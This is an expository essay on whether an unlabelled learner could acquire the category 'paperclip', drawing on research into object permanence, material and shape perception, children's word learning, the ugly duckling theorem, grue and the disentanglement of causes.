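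Xie and Alanwar tested more directly whether a network represents a hidden object. They showed V-JEPA 2 a moving ball and then removed the strip of the picture where the ball would be. The network filled in the strip, and they checked whether the result was closer to a scene with the ball or to one without it. For one size of the network, the result was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases at first, but in none about a quarter of a second later. Results were better when the ball had stopped before it disappeared, with averages from 13% to 41% depending on the size of the network.

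The network had detected the ball, but its predictor made almost no use of this information. When a ball went into a box, a simple classifier could tell from the encoder's representation of the closed box that the ball was inside, for the full three and a half seconds of the clip. Half a second after the box closed, the same classifier found the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs. Such a predictor handles a closed box much like the solid blocks in the hide-and-seek game.

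A short period of extra training with animated containers raised the share of predictions that included the ball to 100%, and raised the network's score on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. Training without containers raised the IntPhys score just as much, and even training in which objects jumped to a random position in every frame raised it to 88.7%, so a higher score doesn't necessarily reflect object permanence. V-JEPA's 98% score in 2025 is therefore weaker evidence for lasting objects than it first appeared to be. Xie and Alanwar used simple animated scenes, and further training on ordinary video made the network represent a moving hidden ball for more than a second, so its weakness with hidden objects is probably not a permanent limit of the method.

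*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a network can find separate bodies. The network receives one complete video frame and a tenth of the patches from another frame, less than half a second later, and predicts the rest. The complete frame shows what things look like, and the patches show how they move. To find an object, a program shifts one small patch of a picture and records which other parts the network predicts will move with it. Those parts count as one object, so the procedure is close to Spelke's principle of cohesion.

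After training on 868 hours of BabyView video, the network outlined objects about as well as some systems trained on outlines drawn by people, though slightly less well than the best of them. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did almost as well. But Aw and colleagues did not test object permanence, and the network processes only two frames at a time. They also acknowledge that they built in the procedure for finding objects, and they do not claim to explain how named categories arise.

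### How much people have already supplied

People chose what to record in nearly all the video these networks trained on, and Garrido and colleagues found that this choice matters. V-JEPA did best when it learned from tutorials, in which the person filming usually wants viewers to see clearly what happens to an object. It was almost at chance after training only on short clips of people handling things. Similarly, Aw and colleagues report that earlier self-supervised methods performed much worse after training on children's video than after training on curated collections such as ImageNet. The difference may be due partly to blur and lack of variety, but some of what those methods seemed to learn from raw images probably came from the photographers' habit of centring their subjects. Centring makes two random pieces of a photograph likely to show the same thing, whereas in an image of an untidy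 desk, one piece might show a stapler and the other a cup.

Designers also influence which things a network treats as alike. In the 2008 exchange about paperclips, a participant asked who decides which similarities matter. For a network that learns from altered pictures, the person who chooses the alterations decides some of them. Changing the colours trains the network to treat a red clip and a blue one as alike. Enlarging and shrinking pieces of the pictures trains it to ignore size, which is one of the easiest ways to tell a paperclip from a one-pound figurine of one. These choices are far too general to define a paperclip, but they mean that the similarities the network learns come partly from its designers and not only from the world.

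Head-camera footage has no photographer choosing the shots, but other people still influence what it shows. Parents buy the toys, hold things up and put them within reach, and the child turns to look. Infants learn under these conditions, so the footage is a fair test of what a child could learn, but a less fair test of what a learner could do without human help. The wandering robot would avoid that help only in a place without people, where it would be unlikely to find a paperclip.

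### From a body to a paperclip

There is fairly good evidence that a learner without labels can come to treat a connected, movable piece of the world as one thing while it is in view. The evidence that it still represents the thing when it is hidden is good for infants and chicks but mixed for networks. A loose paperclip is connected and movable, so a network like that of Aw and colleagues could probably outline one on a desk.

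No experiment described here has produced comparable evidence for "a paperclip". Such evidence would require a learner to group a clip with clips it had never seen, and to separate them all from hairpins, without labelled examples. Finding bodies is only part of this task and may hinder it. If the program shifted a patch on a clip holding ten sheets together, the network might well move the paper too, and the program would then outline the whole bundle as one object.

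## Whether shape and material are learned, and which one counts

A learner that can outline a loose clip on a desk still has to decide which other objects are the same kind of thing. A plastic Gem clip has the same shape as a steel one, while a steel hairpin is made of the same material as the steel clip. The commenter complained that an AI has no native terms for either property. If so, the learner has to acquire both from its senses and then work out how much weight to give each when it groups objects.

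### Material in a picture

A camera doesn't measure material. For a matte surface under one lamp, the brightness of a patch in the image is

brightness = strength of the lamp × reflectance × cos θ,

where reflectance is the fraction of light that the surface sends back, and θ is the angle by which the surface tilts away from the lamp. Since cos 60° = 0.5, a surface that reflects 40% of the light and faces the lamp looks exactly as bright as one that reflects 80% and tilts away by 60 degrees. From a single patch, nobody can tell whether the material is dark, the surface is tilted or the lamp is weak. Steel is harder still, because a shiny surface mostly shows its surroundings. If someone moves a paperclip from a windowsill to a drawer, nearly every pixel in its image changes, although the steel does not.

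Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, argue that a learner could separate these causes without being told they exist. A small number of causes produces all the variety in the images, so the most compact way to describe an image is by its causes. Each cause also changes images in its own way. A network that only has to compress images might therefore discover the causes.

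To test this, they made 10,000 computer-generated images of bumpy surfaces. The images varied in the pattern and depth of the bumps, the colour, the lighting (one of six natural environments) and whether the surface was glossy or nearly matte. Without any labels, the network had to summarise each image in ten numbers, which it then used to help predict the image one pixel at a time.

After training, the matte surfaces clustered together in the space of those ten numbers, and the glossy ones formed several groups, one for each kind of lighting. The raw pixels showed no such pattern. A flat boundary through the space separated glossy from matte surfaces in 99.3% of new images, compared with 99.4% for networks trained with the right answers. The researchers needed labels to position the boundary, as Google's team needed labelled cat images to find its cat unit. But a flat boundary in ten dimensions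 has only eleven adjustable numbers, so the network must have done most of the sorting without labels.

The network also made mistakes like people's. Twenty people rated the gloss of 50 new surfaces, and the network's values accounted for 84% of the variation in their ratings. The true reflectance accounted for 73%, and the networks trained on the right answers accounted for 40%. People tend to see a bumpier surface as glossier even when the material is the same. The unlabelled network predicted the general pattern of these errors in 18 of 20 series of images where only the depth of the bumps increased. Storrs and colleagues had picked series on which the two kinds of network disagreed. That is a good way to decide between them, but it probably exaggerates the gap compared with random images.

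A learner can acquire at least one aspect of material from images alone. However, the simulated world had only a few causes, which the experimenters varied independently. In an office, thin curved things are usually metal and large flat things are usually wood or paper, so the effects of shape and material are harder to separate. The network also failed on surfaces very different from those it was trained on, such as fabrics with bold patterns.

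Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026), in *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, collected ratings for thousands of images of differently shaped objects. People agreed with one another, but their ratings differed systematically from the objects' true reflectance. Only deep networks, which have many layers, could estimate the true reflectance, whereas very small networks could reproduce the human ratings. The gloss people see may therefore be a fairly simple property of images. A very capable learner might learn a more accurate measure, and would then disagree with people about which of two paperclips is shinier.

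### Looking like steel and being steel

Gloss is one of many ways in which materials differ. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues (2025) tried to find all the main ones. They collected three photographs of each of 200 materials, including algae and zinc. More than 5,000 people recruited online then made 1.87 million choices about which of two photographs looked more like a third. Their answers depended on the alternative, so chrome seemed similar to moonstone when the other option was paper, but not when it was tin.

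A model that scored each photograph on 36 dimensions predicted 71.9% of choices it had not seen. Guessing would give 50%, and people disagree enough that no single model for everyone could exceed 73.8%, so the model achieved about 92% of the possible improvement over guessing. Some of its dimensions describe appearance, such as colour and texture. Others describe how a material behaves, such as viscous or spongy, or name a class, such as metal or wood. The dimensions also include "thin" and "small", which sound more like descriptions of shape and size.

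Thirty-six numbers is few enough to suggest that a vocabulary for materials could be quite compact. But Schmidt and colleagues chose their materials from a list of 8,671 English nouns, and the people who compared the photographs had spent years touching metal and wood. Similarity between the meanings of the words explained only 11% of the variation in the judgements, so people were not simply comparing names. They may still have used what they knew about how the things in the photographs feel, in which case a learner that had only the photographs might never develop a dimension for metal.

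Appearance is also an unreliable guide to what an object is made of. A steel clip with a plastic coating looks like plastic, and a plastic clip with a chrome finish looks like steel. The soft and springy wires that met every number in the corrected recipe would look identical. The office learner would have to use its mechanical hand to tell such things apart. The corrected clip weighs about 0.6 grams in steel and less than 0.1 grams in an ordinary plastic. The steel clip sticks to a magnet, and a clip made of springy wire returns to its shape after a gentle pull.

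These tests would give the learner a concept of material based on how objects behave, such as whether they are heavy for their size, magnetic or springy. For someone who wants clips that grip, these properties are more useful to know than the molecular make-up.

### Shape from changing views

From above, the corrected clip shows the familiar double loop. From the side, it looks like a straight piece of wire 3.0 cm long and 0.1 cm thick. A learner that compared images directly would group the side view with nails and pins, and the view from above with something else. To treat both as views of one shape, it has to work out a three-dimensional form that would produce both.

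Movement makes it possible to learn shape from images alone. If a camera follows 20 points on a rigid object through 10 views, it records 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 numbers, because each point has two coordinates in each view. Describing the shape takes 3 × 20 = 60 numbers, and describing the object's position and orientation takes six for each view, or another 60. At most 120 unknown numbers must therefore fit 400 observations, so nearly all wrong shapes will fail to fit. A learner that predicts views of rigid objects well is therefore likely to represent their shape, even if no one has told it what shape is.

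The calculation assumes that the learner can follow the same points from one view to the next. Wood's chicks had trouble recognising an object whose views changed abruptly, which may be because they could not connect the views. Shiny wire poses another problem because its brightest spots are reflections, which slide along the metal as it turns. A learner that mistook them for marks on the wire would get the shape wrong, so it needs to learn about shape and gloss together, using some knowledge of each to judge the other.

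Size is also missing. A one-pound steel figurine with the same proportions as the clip would be about 27 cm long and would look the same as the clip if it were nine times as far away. A moving camera can recover shape, but not scale unless the learner knows how far the camera has moved. Reaching out and touching the object would also reveal its size.

Human infants seem to need time, and possibly words, before they represent shape as abstractly as adults do. Augustine, Smith and Jones (2011) discuss experiments with caricatures of familiar objects, which keep only a few simple geometric parts. Younger children recognised detailed models but not the caricatures. The ability to recognise both develops within about six months in late infancy, and the number of object names a child knows predicts it better than age does. Children who are slow to learn names are also slow to recognise the caricatures.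 These findings are correlational, so learning names may help children notice overall shape, or noticing overall shape may help them learn names. If learning names helps children notice overall shape, a de novo learner would have to learn to notice it some other way.

### Networks that went by texture

A learner can represent shape and still ignore it when sorting things. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that ordinary image networks do roughly this. They made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, and asked people and networks to name them. People named the shape, while the networks mostly named the texture. The usual score is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues,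 2025) gives typical scores of 0.96 for adults, 0.90 for four-year-olds and 0.2 to 0.4 for networks.

A network that relies on texture might sort clips by their metallic glint. However, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the 2019 finding that networks do this. They point out that the texture in the 2019 pictures often included contours and colours from the original object, and that it covered the background as well as the object, so there was much more of it. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

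Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut a photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and to disrupt the shapes of parts they used a 6 × 6 grid. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps edges, and removed colour by converting to grey. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of words. The figures show how much of their normal accuracy people and networks kept, in per cent:

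| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smooth texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 is a standard image network, and its two rows differ only in training. Losing texture hurt its performance much less than losing the shapes of parts. Better training closed much of the gap with people, so the network's design alone doesn't explain the weakness. CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, came closest to people in every column, but a de novo learner couldn't be trained this way because it has no captions.

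The method also has flaws. Shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces, and some modern training methods alter pictures in similar ways, so networks trained with them may have been better prepared for the test. Most of the photographs had also been easy for a ResNet-50.

The column for the 3 × 3 shuffle matters most for paperclips. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy even though the shuffle broke up the overall shape, because a piece that shows a dog's face is enough to recognise a dog. No single piece of a paperclip is enough, since any centimetre of it is straight or bent wire that could equally have come from a hairpin. Only the arrangement of the bends distinguishes the two. A network that relies on the shapes of parts would do well on most photographs but would probably confuse paperclips with hairpins.

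Lu and colleagues made networks rely more on overall shape by imitating how human vision develops. Newborns see a blurred, faint world with little colour, so the training pictures were degraded in the same way and then gradually improved, following human vision from birth to age 25. On a collection of 1.5 million images, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 0.34 for shape and recognised 63.0% of objects. A mild version of the new training raised these figures to 0.70 and 65.0%. A stronger version scored 0.83 for shape but recognised about four percentage points fewer objects than the ordinary network. The strongest version scored 0.90 for shape, the same as four-year-olds.

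Most of the effect came from contrast. Networks trained with only the development of contrast scored 0.73, while those trained with only the gradual sharpening scored 0.41. The order of the stages also mattered, since the networks relied less on shape when the researchers shuffled the stages randomly.

These scores come from the kind of picture Burgert and colleagues criticised. Their criticism affects the comparison with people more than the comparison between networks, since all the networks saw the same pictures. The networks in this study also did better on a different test, in which a familiar shape is hidden in the layout of a natural scene. The strongest version named the shape in 36.2% of images, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. ChatGPT-4o scored 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2%, even when instructed to look for a hidden shape. Those two models date from 2024 and 2025,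 and newer ones may do better, but in these two, size and training on a great deal of human text did not by themselves produce a human-like ability to recognise overall shape.

Most of these networks trained with labels, but the balanced version of the method also raised shape scores in networks that trained without them. The method itself changes only how clear the pictures are at each stage of training, and adds no information about objects or kinds. A de novo learner might therefore come to rely on surface detail if its camera were sharp from the first day, or on shape if its camera started out poor and slowly improved, even if it saw the same office in both cases.

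### What children do with a new word

In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones studied which features children rely on when they learn a name. As Scientific American describes it, a researcher showed a child a wooden toy, called it a "dax", then brought out seven others. Some had the same shape but a different size, some were the same size but made of cloth or sponge, and others had the same size and texture but a different shape. According to Macmillan's *Shape bias*, a textbook illustration of the results, children most often gave the name to the toys with the same shape, even if the size or texture differed. Psychologists call this the *shape bias*. A child who learned the word "paperclip" from a steel Gem clip and followed this bias would apply it to a plastic one and not to a hairpin, but would also apply it to the 27 cm figurine.

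Children do not go by shape for everything. In *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) gave two-year-olds new words for solid objects and for substances such as hair gel and hand cream. After hearing an object named ("this is my blicket"), a child chose between a whole object of the same shape in another material and several pieces of the original material. For a substance, the choice was between a different substance in the same arrangement and the same substance in a different arrangement. In the second experiment the objects had simple shapes and the substances had elaborate ones, so children who followed the most striking shape would have matched the substances by shape. Two-year-olds chose the match in shape and number 89% of the time for objects and 32% of the time for substances. At two and a half, the figures were 91%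 and 16%.

The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that children learn the difference between things and stuff from grammar, such as "a cup" versus "some sand". Soja and her colleagues found no sign of this in the two-year-olds. Those who had begun to use such phrases did no better than those who had not, and hearing "a blicket" instead of "my blicket" made no difference. Rips and Hespos (2015) note that even infants can anticipate how nonsolid substances behave. A de novo learner could draw the same distinction from video, because a paperclip keeps its shape when pushed and hair gel does not.

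This experiment is less relevant to hairpins than it seems, because the alternative to a whole object was always a set of pieces. Children could have rejected the pieces because they looked broken or because there were several of them. Few people would call the fragments of a steel clip a paperclip, regardless of what they would call a hairpin. The dax experiment is more relevant because every toy in it was whole.

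A third experiment is more relevant to a machine without language. Soja and colleagues report that when nobody named anything, children's choices did not follow the same pattern. So the weight children give to shape may have as much to do with what they expect of names as with how they see the world. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that the standard task uses such simple shapes and exact matches that a child can pass without a sophisticated idea of shape, just by knowing that shape is probably what matters.

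Researchers still dispute where that knowledge comes from. Landau, Smith and Jones hold that learning names trains children to attend to shape. Many of the first names English-speaking children learn, such as "cup" and "ball", each apply to things that are alike in shape, and children come to expect the same of the next name. On the rival view, children already divide the world into objects and substances, and shape is a good clue to what kind of object something is.

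Both sides accept that how much shape and material count depends on context. In *Perception, ontology, and word meaning*, a reply to their critics, Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992) describe evidence from Landau's group that by the age of three, children extend a new noun for an object by shape but a new adjective by colour or texture. If a toy has eyes, three-year-olds look for a match in both texture and shape, presumably because they take it for an animal. In *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format*, preschoolers who saw one example of a category extended its name by shape, but those who saw two often switched to texture. Showing a learner a steel clip and a plastic clip together might instead teach it that material doesn't matter.

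### Speakers of other languages, and a dog

Japanese has no grammatical distinction like the English one between "a cup" and "some sand". In 1997 Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner compared children learning the two languages. Barner and Snedeker (2006) report that Japanese two-year-olds still treated solid objects differently from nonsolid substances. When a solid lump had a simple shape, English speakers extended its name to other things of the same shape, but Japanese speakers did not do so consistently. Both groups went by shape when the shape was complicated.

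English and Yucatec Maya speakers differ more sharply when they compare boxes. In Yucatec, a number needs another word indicating the form of the thing counted, like "sheets" in "two sheets of paper", and many nouns on their own suggest a material. In research published in 1992, the anthropologist John Lucy showed adults a small cardboard box and asked whether a plastic box or a piece of cardboard was more like it. English speakers tended to pick the plastic box, and Yucatec speakers the cardboard. In his later work with Suzanne Gaskins, seven-year-olds in both groups preferred shape, and the difference appeared by about age nine.

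The Yucatec speakers could tell that both boxes were boxes, but they gave more weight to material when the question left the choice open. Language may not fully explain this, because the groups also differed in schooling and in the goods around them. Whatever the cause, people with the same kind of brain and eyes can weigh shape and material differently, so there is little reason to think a machine must weigh them as English speakers do.

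*Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)* describes a pet dog, Gable, who learned the word "gnark" for a new object and then had to fetch one from among others. He chose the object of the same size in 13 of 18 trials (72%) and the object of the same shape in 12 of 19 (63%). Only the first result is statistically significant, and only barely. The two rates are too close to show that he preferred size to shape, although he is sometimes cited as weighing object features differently from other learners. He also tended to take whatever was on the right.

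### The plastic clip and the steel hairpin

Networks also rely on different features when the task changes. Burgert and colleagues trained the same network design on three kinds of image. It depended most on the shapes of parts with everyday photographs, more on colour with medical images, and more on texture with satellite images. A field or a housing estate seen from above has a characteristic pattern but no fixed outline. In every case people had chosen the categories, and training on their labels led the network to use particular features. A de novo learner would not have that guidance.

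Without human categories, the importance of shape and material depends on what the learner needs to predict. To predict which objects a magnet will pick up, the office learner should group the steel clip with the hairpin and leave out the plastic clip. To predict what will slide onto ten sheets of paper and stay there, it needs both shape and springiness. A stiff plastic clip would work, a clip of soft wire might not, and a tight hairpin might work nearly as well as the steel clip.

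English speakers count the plastic clip as a paperclip and the hairpin as something else. Shape is a better guide to that decision than material, perhaps only because shape usually indicates what a thing is for. *Beyond the Shape of Things* holds that adults give priority to function, although Malt and Johnson's rubber sweater suggests that function is not enough. According to the paper, infants start with shape because it is visible at once and stays the same, while a function appears only when somebody uses the object. But infants can learn to extend names by function if someone teaches them.

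## Whether the boundaries of a category are in the data

A learner that can see separate objects and tell steel from plastic still needs a boundary for the category "paperclip". The participant who proposed collecting a million paperclips thought the data would determine that boundary. The machine would take paperclips from different manufacturers and find the 10,000 most alike. Anything would count as a paperclip if, along every dimension the machine measures, it is closer to one of those 10,000 than some other member of the set is. The machine could measure any dimensions, however strange, and its programmers would not have to supply any human values.

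However, a person who collects a million paperclips must already know which factories make paperclips and which make hairpins, and this is most of what the machine was supposed to learn. The clustering only discards the unusual ones. A machine given the contents of a million desk drawers would have a much harder task, because nobody would have sorted them first.

The free choice of dimensions also causes trouble. Suppose the factories made all the sampled clips within one year, and the machine treats the date of manufacture as a dimension. No two clips in the set are more than a year apart, so a clip made more than a year after the newest one fails the test, however good it is. A machine built to make paperclips would then have to stop. The obvious fix is to tell it to ignore the date, but that again raises the question of who decides which differences matter.

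An unnecessary dimension only makes the rule stricter, so it produces false negatives. A missing dimension is worse for a machine that makes things, because a machine that never measures springiness will accept the clip of soft wire.

### Four objects in a drawer

The problem is easiest to see in a drawer that nobody has sorted. Suppose it contains a steel clip, a plastic clip, a steel hairpin and a plastic hairpin, and the office learner has to put them into two groups of two. It measures how different two objects are by

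distance = (weight on shape × difference in shape) + (weight on material × difference in material),

where each difference is 0 if the objects match and 1 if they don't. A good grouping keeps similar things together, so the learner adds up the distances inside the two groups and looks for the smallest total.

| Grouping | Equal weights | Shape doubled | Material doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips together, hairpins together | 2 | 2 | 4 |
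| Steel together, plastic together | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Steel clip with plastic hairpin, plastic clip with steel hairpin | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The first two groupings tie when the weights are equal. Doubling the weight on shape gives the human category, while doubling it on material gives a different one. The objects are the same in every column, so the learner cannot determine from them which column to use.

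The weights can be set unintentionally. Recording lengths in millimetres instead of centimetres, for example, makes every difference in length ten times as large, which gives length ten times the weight. Statisticians usually avoid this by dividing each measurement by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies in the sample. But then the weights depend on which objects are in the drawer. Take 100 objects, half of them clips and half hairpins, of which only ten are plastic. The standard deviation is 0.5 for shape and √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 for material. A steel clip is then at a distance of 1/0.5 = 2 from a steel hairpin and 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 from a plastic clip, so the learner groups it with the hairpin. If half the objects were plastic and only ten were hairpins, the learner would group the steel clip with the plastic one.

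Four objects that combine two features in every possible way are the worst case. If every clip in the office were steel and every hairpin plastic, a learner would form the same groups whether it gave more weight to shape or to material. Real objects often have many features that vary together, and defenders of natural abstractions rely on this when they say that things fall into clumps. Birds, for instance, have feathers, beaks and wings, so a learner could weight these differently and still separate birds from fish. Small office hardware has fewer such features, and manufacturers can combine almost any shape with almost any material.

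### The ugly duckling

A learner cannot avoid choosing weights by considering every property that two objects share. Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) treats each property as the set of objects that have it, so the number of properties two objects share is the number of sets that contain both. If there are n objects, every pair shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, because each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out of a set that contains the pair.

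In the drawer, n is 4 and every pair shares four sets. The steel clip and the plastic clip share the set of clips, the set of everything except the steel hairpin, the set of everything except the plastic hairpin, and the set of all four objects. The steel clip and the plastic hairpin also share four, including one that contains only those two. English has no word for an object that is either a steel clip or a plastic hairpin, but we could call it *matched*. If "matched" counts as much as "clip" and "steel", the steel clip is no more like the plastic clip than it is like the plastic hairpin.

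The theorem applies only to a learner that gives all properties equal weight. No real learner does this, because even a drawer of 100 objects has far too many subsets to consider one by one. The theorem shows that similarity does not exist in the data before anyone has favoured some properties over others.

One could favour the properties that are simplest to describe. Imafuku treats each property as a program that generates a set, and gives a program of length |p| the weight

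e^(−β|p|),

where β is a number that controls how much length matters. If β is zero, all programs count equally, and the ugly duckling theorem returns. If β is very large, only the shortest program matters. At β = ln 2, each extra bit of length halves the weight. Suppose that "clip" and "steel" each take 5 bits to write and "matched", which has to mention both, takes 15. Then "clip" has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of "matched", and the steel clip is much more similar to the plastic clip than to the plastic hairpin.

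That removes the unwanted third grouping from the table. It doesn't decide between the other two, because "clip" and "steel" are equally short in this example and the steel clip is still equally similar to its neighbours on either side. It also depends on the language, as description length always does. Someone could take "clip" and "matched" as the basic terms and define an object as steel if it is a matched clip or an unmatched hairpin. "Steel" would then have a longer description than "matched".

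### Green, grue and the clock

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had used the same trick against the idea that evidence alone determines what we should expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* gives his example, in which every emerald examined before some future time t was green. Goodman called a thing *grue* if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, the next one first examined after t will be blue.

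Goodman argued that "grue" is not artificial merely because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a second word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". The two languages are symmetrical, and neither grammar nor meaning determines which is right. "Clip", "steel" and "matched" are related in the same way. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) presented a general theorem that covers both grue emeralds and ugly ducklings.

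Goodman's answer was that "green" is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it, or words for the same things, in more past predictions. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, he favors the one whose terms are better entrenched. This describes how people choose, but a learner starting from scratch has no record of past predictions. It would build one as it learned, and whichever terms it happened to start with would become entrenched.

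Grue is probably not a serious problem for a machine with a camera, though. A green-sensitive element in the camera responds to green light in the same way before and after t. To detect grue, the machine would need to connect the element to a clock. A speaker of the grue language could describe the ordinary element as the one that changes its response at t, but nothing physical in it changes. So the hardware makes green easier to detect than grue, even if nobody intended this. It gives shape no similar advantage over material, because a learner can measure both without a clock. The choice between the plastic clip and the steel hairpin therefore seems to me a bigger practical problem than grue, although philosophers have written far more about grue.

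The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion includes a plainer case. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are. Both inferences have the same form, so a learner needs some other way to tell them apart. The same problem arises with a batch of paperclips that are all springy and all scratched, because the learner should expect the next good paperclip to be springy but not scratched.

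### What a pointing finger leaves open

The engineer could try to help by holding up a clip and saying "paperclip". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described why this may not be enough. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) retells his example, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit in the grass. The word could mean a rabbit, a brief stage in a rabbit's life, or a part of a rabbit that is still attached to the rest. Quine held that everything the speaker does is consistent with all of these.

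Some alternative meanings of "paperclip" are easier to rule out than others for the office learner. If it takes the word to mean any bent piece of steel, the engineer can correct it by showing it a plastic clip or a hairpin. She cannot distinguish a clip from an attached part of a clip by pointing, because she always points at both. But this confusion would do little harm, since anyone who makes an attached part of a clip also makes a clip. Further examples can help with the mistakes that matter, which are those that would lead the learner to sort some real object differently from the engineer.

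Most research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, concerns values. Rane and colleagues argue that people and machines first need *concept alignment*, which means understanding the world in terms of the same concepts. One of their examples is a young child who thinks a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching somebody pour the same amount into both. She and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly but disagree about what is fair, because only the adult has the concept of volume.

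Another of their examples is an image classifier that learned to call a picture a wolf if there was snow in the background. A person who heard only its answers might have thought it had the right concept. An office learner whose engineer always held up paperclips against a sheet of white paper could make a similar mistake. Rane and colleagues hope that sensory experience, together with continued interaction and correction, will give people and machines a shared understanding. Their position paper has no experiment of its own, so it supports the need for shared concepts better than it supports this way of getting them.

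### A theorem about separating causes

So far the learner has had "shape" and "material" as ready-made features. The gloss network, which separated shiny from matte surfaces without labels, suggests that a learner can find such features itself. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that a learner is not guaranteed to find them.

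A representation is *disentangled* if each separate cause of variation in the images has its own number. One number might track shape and another material, so that replacing steel with plastic changes only the second. The theorem states that when data come from two or more independent causes, there are infinitely many ways to recombine those causes into new variables with the same probability distribution. Each new variable depends on every old one. The old and new variables can generate the same images with the same frequencies, so a learner that has only the images cannot tell them apart.

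The bell curve gives the simplest example. Let s stand for shape and m for material, and suppose both are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

u = (s + m)/√2 and v = (s − m)/√2.

The new variables u and v are also independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A learner could therefore describe every object by u and v and predict its images perfectly, yet have no number for shape or for material. Locatello and colleagues point out that the result does not depend on the bell curve and holds, for example, when all values in a range are equally likely.

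The drawer is a version of this with yes-or-no features. If all four kinds of object are equally common, "clip" and "steel" are statistically independent and each applies to half the objects. The same is true of "clip" and "matched". In the second pair of terms, the steel clip differs from the plastic hairpin in one feature and from the steel hairpin in two, so a learner that counted differences would treat the steel clip as more similar to the plastic hairpin than to the steel one.

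The theorem doesn't make the task impossible in practice. Locatello and colleagues say that the real world may have structure that a learner can exploit if its design includes suitable assumptions, or *inductive biases*. They left video and other sequences out of their study because the relations between successive frames can help. If a clip turns over on video, its apparent outline changes but its material doesn't, which is a reason to represent the two separately. The theorem also covers only independent causes, and shape and material are not independent in an office. However, Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for dependent causes.

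The researchers then tested six existing methods for learning disentangled representations. They ran each method at six settings, with 50 random starting points per setting, on seven sets of simple images, for a total of 12,600 trained networks. They knew what had produced each image, so they could score the results. The random starting point and the setting seemed to matter more than the method. Some networks did well, but there seemed to be no way to identify them without the true answers. The researchers also found no evidence that disentangled representations made later learning easier. The methods date from 2018 or earlier and the images were much simpler than an office, so the experiment is weaker evidence about current networks than the theorem is.

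These results bear on an argument that any body of data has only one best organisation. Kaj Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, suggested that a given task and kind of data may have an optimal organisation that emerges naturally, so that people and machines would tend to learn the same concepts. One reader thought this followed from the idea of an optimum, since a fixed goal, fixed limits and fixed data can have only one best solution, apart from equivalent encodings.

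But there may be more than one optimum. With equal weights, the drawer has two best groupings, and they are not encodings of the same thing. The exception for equivalent encodings also weakens the argument considerably, because s and m are equivalent to u and v in that sense, yet the engineer cares about the difference between them. Sotala noted that the argument needs two more assumptions: that the same organisation suits both brain cells and digital computers, and that the human brain has come close to it. He thought the first was probably not literally true, and that the second might hold for combining sight and touch but not for recent tasks such as abstract mathematics. The same reader replied that brains and artificial networks do learn similar edge detectors at their first stage, but detecting edges falls far short of recognising a paperclip.

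### Cups, bowls, bottles and jars

People who see the same objects can disagree about which everyday category they belong to, which suggests that the boundaries of these categories are not in the data. In 1973 the linguist William Labov published experiments in which people named drawings of vessels with handles. The vessels ranged from about as wide as they were deep to two and a half times as wide. Nearly everyone called the narrow ones cups. More people said "bowl" as the vessels got wider, but no single width separated cups from bowls.

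Labov also asked people to imagine that the vessel held coffee, mashed potatoes or flowers. People were more likely to call the same drawing a bowl if they imagined mashed potatoes in it, and a cup if they imagined coffee. The boundary between cups and bowls therefore depended on the imagined contents as well as the shape. A learner with a perfect record of the vessels, but no idea what people put in them, could learn that the shapes form a continuous series but not where English speakers divide it.

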